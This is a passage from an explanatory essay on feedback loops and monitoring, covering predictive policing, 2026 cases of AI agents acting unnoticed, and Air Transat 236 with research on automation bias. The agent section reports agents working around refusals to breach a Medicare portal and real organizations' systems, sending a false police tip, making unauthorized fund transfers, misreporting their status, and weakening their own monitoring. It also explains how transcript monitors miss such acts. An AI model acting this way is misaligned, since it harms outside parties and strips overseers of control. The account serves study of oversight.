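Police forces continue to use and develop these systems. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British forces used some form of predictive policing. Britain has since set up a national centre for AI in policing, and *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, lists predictive analytics among the available tools. In Florida, university researchers and the Sarasota police began a pilot in February 2026 to forecast crime and help decide where to send patrols, according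 to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал.

Some newer systems select people instead of places. In September 2026 Techdirt described an investigation by 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse financial and other data to choose drivers for local police to stop. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they search, so if the units use those finds to choose the next drivers, the same kind of loop could develop. The published description does not establish whether the units use the finds this way.

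### Measuring the loop

To measure the loop, a department needs some data that the model's predictions did not shape, such as records from patrols assigned at random. Sculley and colleagues recommend randomization for direct loops in general. The smaller the difference the department wants to detect, the more patrol time this takes. If patrols find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 20 percent of visits to another, about 200 random visits to each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the same chance would require about 15,000 visits to each. Random patrols can't correct for officers who search harder in some districts than in others.

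Surveys of crime victims do not depend on the police, so they can reveal differences in reporting as well as the effects of patrols. But Lum and Isaac point out that the American national survey cannot show how much crime goes unrecorded in a particular neighbourhood. To find out, a department would have to pay for many more local interviews, and these would still miss crimes without an obvious victim. For drug use it could use health surveys, though some people conceal their use in those too.

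A cheaper check uses only police records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas to find inconsistencies. The method does not estimate missing crime, and it would probably not detect a distortion that all the similar areas shared.

A department can also hold out whole areas, where it sets patrols by a fixed rule instead of the model. If recorded crime becomes more concentrated where the model directs patrols but not in comparable held-out areas, a feedback loop is a likely explanation. The department has to go without the model's guidance in the held-out areas, possibly for years, and it may struggle to find areas that are similar enough. It also needs to know where its officers actually went. In the Los Angeles trial, officers used their in-car computers to log when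 they entered and left each box.

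## AI agents acting unnoticed, 2026

Companies that run AI agents record far more of what the agents do than anyone can read. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, searched old records and found that their agents had acted on outside websites in ways that nobody intended. One agent had sent the police a false tip about a murder, and another had broken into a government data portal. Each company took about two months to notice.

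### Agents, tools and logs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. A developer gives the model a task and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses to write its next action. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or something stops it.

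An agent's log, or transcript, contains its instructions, actions and results, and often the model's written reasoning. It is a good record of what the agent did but a poorer one of the consequences elsewhere. For example, if an agent submits a form, the log may include the confirmation page but not what the recipient did next.

If an agent's action is recorded in a log that nobody reads, the action has been measured but not displayed. The same is true if a program scans the log for something else and never alerts anyone to the action.

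### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. the model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

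Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to the company, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible given the task, though the company said its view could change with further analysis.

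The same report describes other unwanted submissions. In one test, the company had told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Anthropic judged that the cases in the report had "minimal real-world impact".

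Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and then stopped the test. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic notified them, the police found the tip among the site's submissions, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept a false lead from the detectives, but it also made the police unlikely to notice where the tip came from.

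The public record only partly explains why Anthropic took so long. In a late August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally run automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews 5 percent of its runs, it has a 95 percent chance of missing any particular one. If an agent does the same thing in 20 separate runs, the company still has about a 36 percent chance of missing all of them.

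In August, Anthropic had also scanned transcripts of recent internal evaluations. But it scanned only models it had not yet released, and it was looking for agents that had escaped their test environments or exploited mistakes in the setup. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and its task required real web pages, so the tip probably fell outside the scan on both counts.

The transcript recorded the tip, but most likely no one at Anthropic was shown it, either because nothing had reviewed that transcript or because a monitor had reviewed it without flagging the tip. The public accounts do not establish which. They also do not rule out that someone saw a warning and dismissed it, but nothing published suggests this.

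### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI case has a fuller timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19, Canberra time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent exploited a security flaw and retrieved both public and non-public files.

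The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it responded by searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, when the evidence had been in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days. No public account mentions an earlier alarm. OpenAI's monitoring almost certainly did not show the breach to operators during that time, although the company has not published how it monitored such tests in June.

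OpenAI took another 29 days to notify the Australians. The company attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On September 10, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Staff opened the email about 35 hours later, in a daily check. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

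| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | July 18 | June 19 |
| Company noticed | September 28, after 72 days | By August 12, after up to 54 days |
| Company told the organization affected | October 7, after 9 more days | September 10, after 29 more days |
| Company's evidence | A transcript | Records of past runs |
| What led to the discovery | Not settled by public accounts | A search prompted by another intrusion |
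| Affected organization's evidence | The tip, in a list of spam | Not settled by public accounts |

What happened on the government's side is harder to classify. The portal processed the agent's requests and refused some of them, so it could have recorded a suspicious pattern. The public accounts do not establish whether it kept such a record or had an alarm that should have gone off, so the breach may have been unmeasured or undisplayed to the Australians. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

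OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches tests in real time and that an alarm goes off if an agent uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports. The Medicare notification had taken 83 days. The improvement suggests that most of that delay was avoidable, but by October OpenAI was also under heavy political pressure to report quickly, so the new monitoring may not be the only reason for the faster notice.

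### Searching millions of transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. None of those organizations had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026).

Staff had also been wrong about these tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet as consistent with a simulation, but it was still investigating this explanation in late August. In one of the three cases, the model concluded on its own that the system it had entered was real, and stopped.

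The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the larger search that followed. A program checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

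At one minute each, the flagged transcripts would take one person about 77 working years to read. Companies therefore have to let software choose what people see, and they can easily miss anything the software was not set up to find. Anthropic published these results 19 days before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. The search included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether the Philadelphia run was among them. If it was, the reviewing model could have followed its instructions and still passed over the tip, because the search was for unauthorized access to computer systems.

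People can also reject what the software finds. Anthropic's August post gives an example from training tasks, not incidents on the internet. Automated monitors flagged some tasks as flawed, for instance because a model could earn a reward by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have had some reason for doubt, since the company also said it needed to make its detection more precise, but it did not publish how often the monitors were wrong.

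Reviewing a transcript afterwards can explain an agent's action but comes too late to prevent it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from other industries to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They identified a 30-minute monitoring delay as a possible weakness. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would complete 180 actions before the monitor raised an alarm. OpenAI has also reported cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring, so a company cannot assume that its monitoring is intact.

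### Loops through the outside world

An agent creates a feedback loop when it changes something, such as a file or a web page, and then reads the result before choosing its next action. Unlike the loops in predictive policing, this loop does not depend on retraining the model. Only the model's input text changes, so the loop can repeat many times in minutes.

Alexander Pan and colleagues studied such loops in 2024, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model in use gets better at its stated goal while causing harm that the goal does not take into account. In one experiment, a model that could see its earlier Twitter posts repeatedly rewrote them to attract more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another, simulated tools returned errors, and agents responded with actions the user had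 not authorized. For example, an agent that could not pay a bill because an account was short of money might transfer funds from another account without permission. Testing only a model's first response would miss both problems.

Those models are several generations old, but the incidents of 2026 look similar. Anthropic describes most of the cases in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The Medicare agent likewise met a refusal and tried another route. These are individual cases, so they do not establish that the refusals caused the behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to run the same task many times with and without the refusals.

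In control terms, the agent runs a balancing loop, comparing its results with the task and acting to close the gap. An agent can read a refusal, whereas the acid control at Woodland Pulp could not detect the gas it produced. But if the agent treats the refusal as just another obstacle to the answer, it tries something else instead of stopping.

In a group of agents, one agent's output becomes another's evidence. Suppose agent A guesses a date and writes it in a shared file, and agent B copies it into a summary. When A later reads the summary, its guess appears to have independent support, although both documents' dates come from the same guess. A person who checks whether the agents agree would be misled in the same way.

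### Errors that outlast the evidence

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received contained evidence of the mistake.

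Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. For each run, they traced the earliest error that led to the failure and looked for anything in the transcript that contradicted it. The median error began 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, or roughly 60 runs, no agent acted on it. In 31 percent of all runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error.

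These figures need some caution. Claude annotated the transcripts, with one instance reading each, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. It had complete transcripts of failed runs, and contrary evidence is much easier to recognize in hindsight. The study did not include successful runs, so it cannot measure how often agents notice such evidence and recover. Most runs were fairly short, typically about 33 steps in one group of question-answering runs and 9 in another, so the percentages may not apply to newer agents that work for many hours.

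Going back to an earlier point in the run would not always have helped. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. An agent can also have changed something outside itself, which restoring its memory would not undo. In the simulated company, the account would still have had the wrong name.

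Another result came from a simple text search of the original transcripts, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one team of agents, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who saw only that answer would naturally take it for the team's conclusion. The answer was an indirect reading, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, and the transcript contained evidence that it was misleading.

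### What AI monitors leave out

People cannot read all the transcripts, so companies use AI models to review them, and each model needs instructions about what to look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tests whether narrow instructions make models omit dangers they would otherwise report. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In a later study, 83 percent of radiologists searching a scan for lung nodules did not report a gorilla that researchers had added to the image.

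Shin wrote templates that generated 64 text-based radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models received every case with three different instructions. Two other language models then judged whether each response mentioned the urgent problem.

| Model | Report all significant findings | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule |
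|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are not surprising, because that instruction barred the models from mentioning anything else. The results for the detailed work-up matter more, because that request did not forbid other findings and a doctor would want to hear about a life-threatening one. The omissions were not due to a lack of medical knowledge, since each model reported nearly all the urgent problems when asked an open question.

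The effect was weaker in a set of 36 driving cases, where the dangers were more obvious. Across all seven models in the study, it ranged from minimal to complete, and one leading model reliably reported dangers anyway. The models in the table are no longer among the strongest available.

Shin did not test models that review agents' transcripts, so the results are only indirect evidence about them. Still, a monitor told to look for break-ins could plausibly pass over a false police tip that the same model would flag if asked whether anything in the transcript was worrying. In a small test of 24 cases, Shin added a separate model that asked an open-ended question of this kind, and it recovered every omitted finding. Using such a reviewer on hundreds of millions of transcripts would be expensive and would probably produce more false alarms for people to sort through.

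## Why people disbelieve correct readings: Air Transat 236 and the experiments

A reviewer that raises more alarms, like the one Shin tested, helps only if people believe the alarms. On August 24, 2001, the two pilots of Air Transat flight 236 saw their fuel readings fall much faster than two engines could burn it, and concluded that a computer had gone wrong. The readings were correct, and the Airbus A330, flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board, ran out of fuel over the Atlantic at night. The pilots glided for 19 minutes to Lajes, in the Azores, and everyone survived.

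The fullest account is *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the final report by GPIAA, Portugal's accident investigation agency. After the landing, the voice recorder accidentally overwrote 90 minutes of cockpit sound, so most of what is known about how the pilots reached their conclusion comes from what they said later.

### The leak and the automatic transfer

A week earlier, mechanics had replaced the right engine and fitted the new one with incompatible fuel and hydraulic tubes. The tubes rubbed, and at 4:38 a.m. Greenwich time the fuel tube cracked. The leak eventually reached more than 13 metric tons an hour, about five times what one engine burns. But it started slowly, and when the crew made a routine fuel check at 4:58, the total was within 0.2 tons of what they expected.

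The first odd readings were from the right engine's oil, which was at 65°C, compared with 110°C on the left, and at 150 psi instead of 80. The oil quantity was also low. Fuel cools the oil in a heat exchanger on its way to the engine. The crack was just beyond this exchanger, so far more fuel than usual was flowing through it. The cold oil thickened, which raised its pressure and slowed its return to the reservoir where the gauge measures the quantity. The readings were correct and resulted from the fuel leak, but Rolls-Royce worked this out only afterwards. The crew's manuals described nothing like these readings, the airline's maintenance staff could not explain them by radio, and the pilots suspected they were wrong.

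While the crew worked on the oil problem, the aircraft's computers were moving fuel. The A330 has a tank in its tail, and the computers send fuel forward from it if a wing tank runs low. Between 5:11 and 5:30 they sent the last 3.2 tons into the right wing, which was feeding the leak. This balancing loop was working as designed, and by topping up the right wing it kept down the difference in fuel between the wings that would have triggered a message to the crew.

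GPIAA gives two figures for how long this delayed the message, 15 minutes in its findings and 25 in a footnote. The 15-minute figure fits the leak rate better, because the leak was running at about 10 to 13 tons an hour during the transfer, and 3.2 tons would have lasted 15 to 20 minutes at that rate.

A green memo on the screen showed the transfer, but the pilots did not recall seeing it. The same memo appears on normal flights. On this flight it came on too early and stayed on for 19 minutes, then changed by one letter, from TRIM TANK XFR to TRIM TANK XFRD.

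| Time | Fuel on board (tons) | Leak (tons an hour) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:38 | 23.7 | 0.5 | The fuel tube cracked. |
| 5:11 | 18.7 | 9.7 | The main transfer from the tail tank began. |
| 5:33 | 12.3 | 13.7 | A white advisory message appeared because the right wing had 3 tons less fuel than the left. |
| 5:36 | 11.4 | 13.8 | The crew began feeding both engines from the left wing. |
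| 5:45 | 8.7 | About 13 | They turned towards Lajes. |
| 5:54 | 5.9 | 13.5 | They began feeding both engines from the right wing instead. |
| 6:13 | 0.7 | 0 | The right engine stopped. |
| 6:26 | 0 | 0 | The left engine stopped, about 65 nautical miles from Lajes. |

At 5:36 the captain responded to the imbalance by opening the crossfeed, a valve that connects the two sides of the fuel system, and turning off the right wing's pumps. He did this from memory. The written checklist contained a caution to use a different procedure if the crew suspected a leak.

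The left wing had been losing 2.6 tons of fuel an hour to its own engine. With the crossfeed open, it supplied both engines and the leak, and lost about 18.9 tons an hour. By 5:49 the two sides were level at about 3.6 tons each. The procedure had balanced the fuel as intended, but it had also drained most of the fuel that the leak could not otherwise have reached.

The crew could have kept the left engine running by leaving the crossfeed valve closed. GPIAA calculated that the aircraft would then have landed at Lajes with about 3.9 tons of fuel in the left wing. Shutting down the leaking engine at 5:45, as the leak procedure required, would have left 5.1 tons.

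The change at 5:54 protected the fuel left on the good side. Five minutes later, the maintenance staff asked whether the left engine might be leaking, and the captain switched back. GPIAA describes this switch as momentary and of little consequence, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that the left wing lost an average of 11.2 tons an hour over the next 14 minutes. That is about 2.6 tons, of which the left engine would have burned only about 0.6.

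### Blaming the computer

The pilots gave several reasons for doubting the fuel readings. The loss was too large and sudden to believe. The engines were running normally, the fuel-flow gauges showed nothing unusual, and no warning had appeared. The flight documents showed no mistake in the amount of fuel loaded, and the cabin crew looked out at the wings and saw no leak.

Some of these reasons were much weaker than others. Someone looking for leaking fuel from a lit cabin at night would probably see nothing even if there was a leak, and it was still very dark outside after a flight attendant turned off the lights. The lack of a warning was also weak evidence, because the aircraft had no warning for fuel leaks. The normal fuel flow was a better reason for doubt, though it mainly showed that the engines were getting enough fuel.

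The pilots also never fully committed to the computer theory. They used the words "fuel leak" several times, and the captain fed the engines from the right wing partly in case its tank was leaking. When fuel was down to about 7 tons, he considered the leak procedure but rejected it because he thought it would require a descent to 20,000 feet and reduce the aircraft's range. GPIAA attributes this to framing bias, a tendency to risk a large loss rather than accept a smaller, certain one. He may instead have overlooked that the procedure's most useful step, closing the crossfeed, did not require descending.

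Two earlier crews had faced similar evidence. In June 1997, the crew of a Virgin A340 compared the fuel on board with the amount that should have remained, correctly inferred a leak and turned back to London. In August 1997, an Air France A320 crew considered a false indication one possible explanation, partly because they knew of several earlier false indications. Like the Air Transat crew, they opened the crossfeed to balance the fuel between the wings. They closed it in time to save one engine and landed with about 0.9 tons of fuel.

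Airbus responded to such incidents by adding a leak checklist and the caution that the Air Transat captain did not read, but it did not add a leak warning to the A330 or train crews to recognize leaks. The Virgin crew's success indicates that pilots could identify a leak from the readings, so the Air Transat crew's mistake was not inevitable, though the Air France case makes it look less like a personal failing. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew forced to make emergency* describes criticism of the Air Transat crew's procedures and a recommendation that the aircraft warn crews when the figures for fuel used and fuel remaining become inconsistent.

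### When disbelief is reasonable

Suppose a serious fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. A sensor never misses it, but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks where there is no fault. In 100,000 checks, the sensor will give 100 true alarms, and the 99,900 checks without a fault will produce 999 false ones. Only about 9 percent of the alarms are true, so an operator who has just a single alarm to go on is right to think it is probably false.

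The example is fairly realistic. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often give mostly false warnings, because the dangers they are meant to detect are rare.

A second sensor of the same kind, whose false alarms are independent of the first one's, would also detect all 100 faults, but it would give a false alarm in only about 10 of the 999 cases where the first sensor did. If both sensors sound, the fault is real in 100 cases out of 110, or about 91 percent.

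The same result follows from the odds. Each alarm is 100 times as likely with the fault as without it, so each one multiplies the odds of a fault by 100, from 1:999 to 100:999 and then to 10,000:999.

An operator can go wrong here by judging each alarm separately. The first alarm is probably false, so the operator dismisses it. When the second sounds, the operator starts again from 1 in 1,000 and dismisses that alarm as probably false too. Each judgement would be sound if there were only one alarm, but the operator is ignoring the first alarm when judging the second, even though the first had already raised the probability of the fault about 90 times.

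The 91 percent figure depends heavily on independence. Two sensors may share a power supply, a computer or a patch of icy air, and one problem can then make both give false alarms. If some of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause that always sets off both, the second alarm adds much less:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that both sensors sound without a fault | Chance of a fault if both sound |
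|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 48% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 17% |
| All | 1% | 9% |

Even if only a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause, two alarms together leave roughly even odds that the problem is real. Shared causes also make it easier to dismiss a whole group of readings, as the staff at Three Mile Island did with those from the thermocouples.

On flight 236, the fuel total, the imbalance message and the forecast of fuel at Lisbon all depended on the same tank measurements. A single fault in the measuring system could have made all three wrong, so the crew had some reason to treat them as one piece of evidence. But the oil readings came from other sensors, and at 5:52 another message reported abnormal pressure across the right engine's fuel filter. To explain all of this, a computer fault would have had to affect the oil, filter and fuel readings, all on the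 right side.

This argument was harder to make in the cockpit, because nobody had told the pilots that a fuel leak can cool the oil. An operator can treat a strange reading as evidence of a fault only if they know that the fault could produce it. To the crew, the oil readings looked like an earlier sign that the instruments were unreliable, and GPIAA found that these readings added to the uncertainty.

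A low probability can still justify action. At 9 percent, there are about ten false alarms for every true one, so responding is worthwhile if missing a real fault would do more than ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. The Air Transat crew had reason to keep the crossfeed valve closed even if they doubted there was a leak, because a closed valve would have done very little harm if the readings had been false.

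### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People adjust to false alarms, though often in a way that makes little sense. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-control task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. If they expected half the alarms to be true, they responded to about half. The other 10 percent or so responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

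Matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability works badly if people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 percent is right only 62.5 percent of the time and misses a quarter of the real problems. When only 25 percent are true, matching misses three-quarters of the real problems. The decision to respond should depend on the consequences of each kind of error, and if missing a problem could cause serious harm, the best policy is usually to respond every time.

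The students had little to lose, and professional operators can often check an alarm before acting on it, so these exact rates probably don't carry over to control rooms, though the basic effect plausibly does. An operator who has seen hundreds of false alarms has correctly learned that the alarm system is unreliable, but may then distrust a real alarm for the same reason, as the crew of Air France 447 may have done when they ignored their stall warning.

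### Missing what reliable automation misses

Reliable automation causes a different problem. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulator (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992). The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. When the computer missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

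Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two levels. The average reliability was therefore the same in both halves of the experiment.

Participants whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer, and whether that constant level was high or low made no significant difference. When the computer stopped detecting any malfunctions in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

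Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments of this type with 40 people in total. The gap in failure detection between constant and changing reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability changed. Apparently, people using the automation could still monitor it but did so less when something else needed their attention, which is almost always the case in a cockpit.

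Even the "high" reliability in these experiments, 87.5 percent, would be far too low for a real aircraft system. Real systems fail much less often, so operators get less practice at spotting failures. That probably makes the problem worse, but these experiments did not test it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that prompted them about important events. The students knew that the gauges were always right. Students with the computer missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3 percent of those events. Many students with the computer also followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them.

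Professional pilots also overlook information about automation, though students may be easier to mislead. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the indicators of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at an indicator but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft.

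That last result means an operator can look straight at a correct reading and still miss its significance. The green memo on flight 236 was a similar indicator. Nobody knows whether the pilots never looked at it or looked and thought nothing of it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people monitor an automated task less closely when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This problem affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

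### Holding on to a first diagnosis

Research on fixation partly explains why an operator who has noticed the readings goes on rejecting them. In *Interference in Visual Recognition* (1964), Bruner and Potter showed people photographs of ordinary objects that slowly came into focus. Those who began with a very blurred image took longer to recognize the object than those who began with a clearer one, even when both groups were looking at an equally sharp picture. Bruner and Potter attributed this partly to wrong guesses that the first group had formed from poor evidence and found hard to give up.

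An operator in a developing emergency usually starts with a blurred picture of what is happening. The Air Transat crew saw the oil readings half an hour before they knew about the fuel problem, and began to suspect that the instruments were wrong. When clearer evidence came, they could attribute that to faulty instruments too.

People who sincerely try to keep an open mind may still look mostly at information related to their first idea. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave expert chess players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who found the familiar sequence said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

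These experiments show that fixation can happen without fear, fatigue or time pressure, so an investigator need not assume that a crew panicked. They provide less evidence about how much stress adds, because the subjects were chess players at a board and people looking at photographs, not crews short of fuel.

In another mechanism GPIAA describes, people adjust their picture of a situation to fit each new fact but rarely re-examine what they have already done. The Air Transat crew opened the crossfeed before they noticed how much fuel was missing. If they had noticed seconds earlier, they might not have opened it. Instead, they searched for explanations while the valve stayed open until the second engine stopped.

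### Trusting and distrusting the same system

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse." The same person can do both within a few minutes, so operators don't divide neatly into those who trust machines too much and those who trust them too little.

The Air Transat pilots had learned to trust their aircraft's monitoring system to alert them to anything serious. It showed only a white advisory, so they took the situation to be less than serious. Their excessive trust in the warnings also contributed to their excessive distrust of the displayed fuel quantity, since one of their reasons for doubting it was that no warning had come with it.

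The psychologist Joachim Meyer calls these two attitudes compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In principle, a detector that gives many false alarms but never misses a fault should produce low compliance and high reliance, because its operator would be right to doubt each alarm and to relax when it was silent.

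Compliance and reliance are not fully separate in practice. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that frequent false alarms reduced both, while frequent misses mainly reduced reliance. People seem to form an overall opinion of a machine as well as a specific one about its alarms. That may be why a false alarm from one instrument can make them trust another, working instrument less.

### Recent studies of control rooms and AI

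One remedy is to give operators fewer unimportant alarms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. One group had ordinary alarms, and a second had alarms sorted by priority. Two more had the sorted alarms plus on-screen procedures, and one of these also had AI support.

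In the hardest scenario, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The group with sorted alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with ordinary ones. In two easier scenarios without a flood of alarms, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed little.

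The benefit of sorting is plausible but not firmly established. Amazu and colleagues made about 30 statistical comparisons between the first two groups, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. With that many comparisons, the error result's p-value of 0.034 isn't very strong evidence. The group with sorted alarms also controlled the temperature setting less accurately. Still, sorting helped during the flood of alarms, which is when it should help.

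People who supervise AI face a harder version of the problem, because a language model's answer usually comes with a persuasive explanation. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who got correct advice throughout scored about 85 percent, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 percent.

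Training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also tested only whether doctors trusted the AI too much. Anthropic's human reviewers made the opposite mistake when they dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks. Their situation was closer to that of Bliss's students, because the monitors that produced the warnings were also sometimes wrong.

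### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Researchers often call the failure to monitor reliable automation "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected that such words only relabel the outcome. An investigator finds that a crew missed a reading, concludes that they were complacent, and then cites the missed reading to support that conclusion. The explanation is circular, and no evidence could prove it wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to describe instead what people were attending to and why.

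Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) as scientific concepts. They argued that researchers can measure all three separately from performance, for example with eye tracking or questionnaires, and can predict when they will change. The concepts are more than labels because these predictions can be proved wrong.

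The 1992 experiment gives the reply some support. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that constant reliability would lead to more missed malfunctions, and it did. A mere label would not have let them predict which group would do worse. But they measured only the misses, not where people looked, so the experiment does not show that a complacent attitude caused them.

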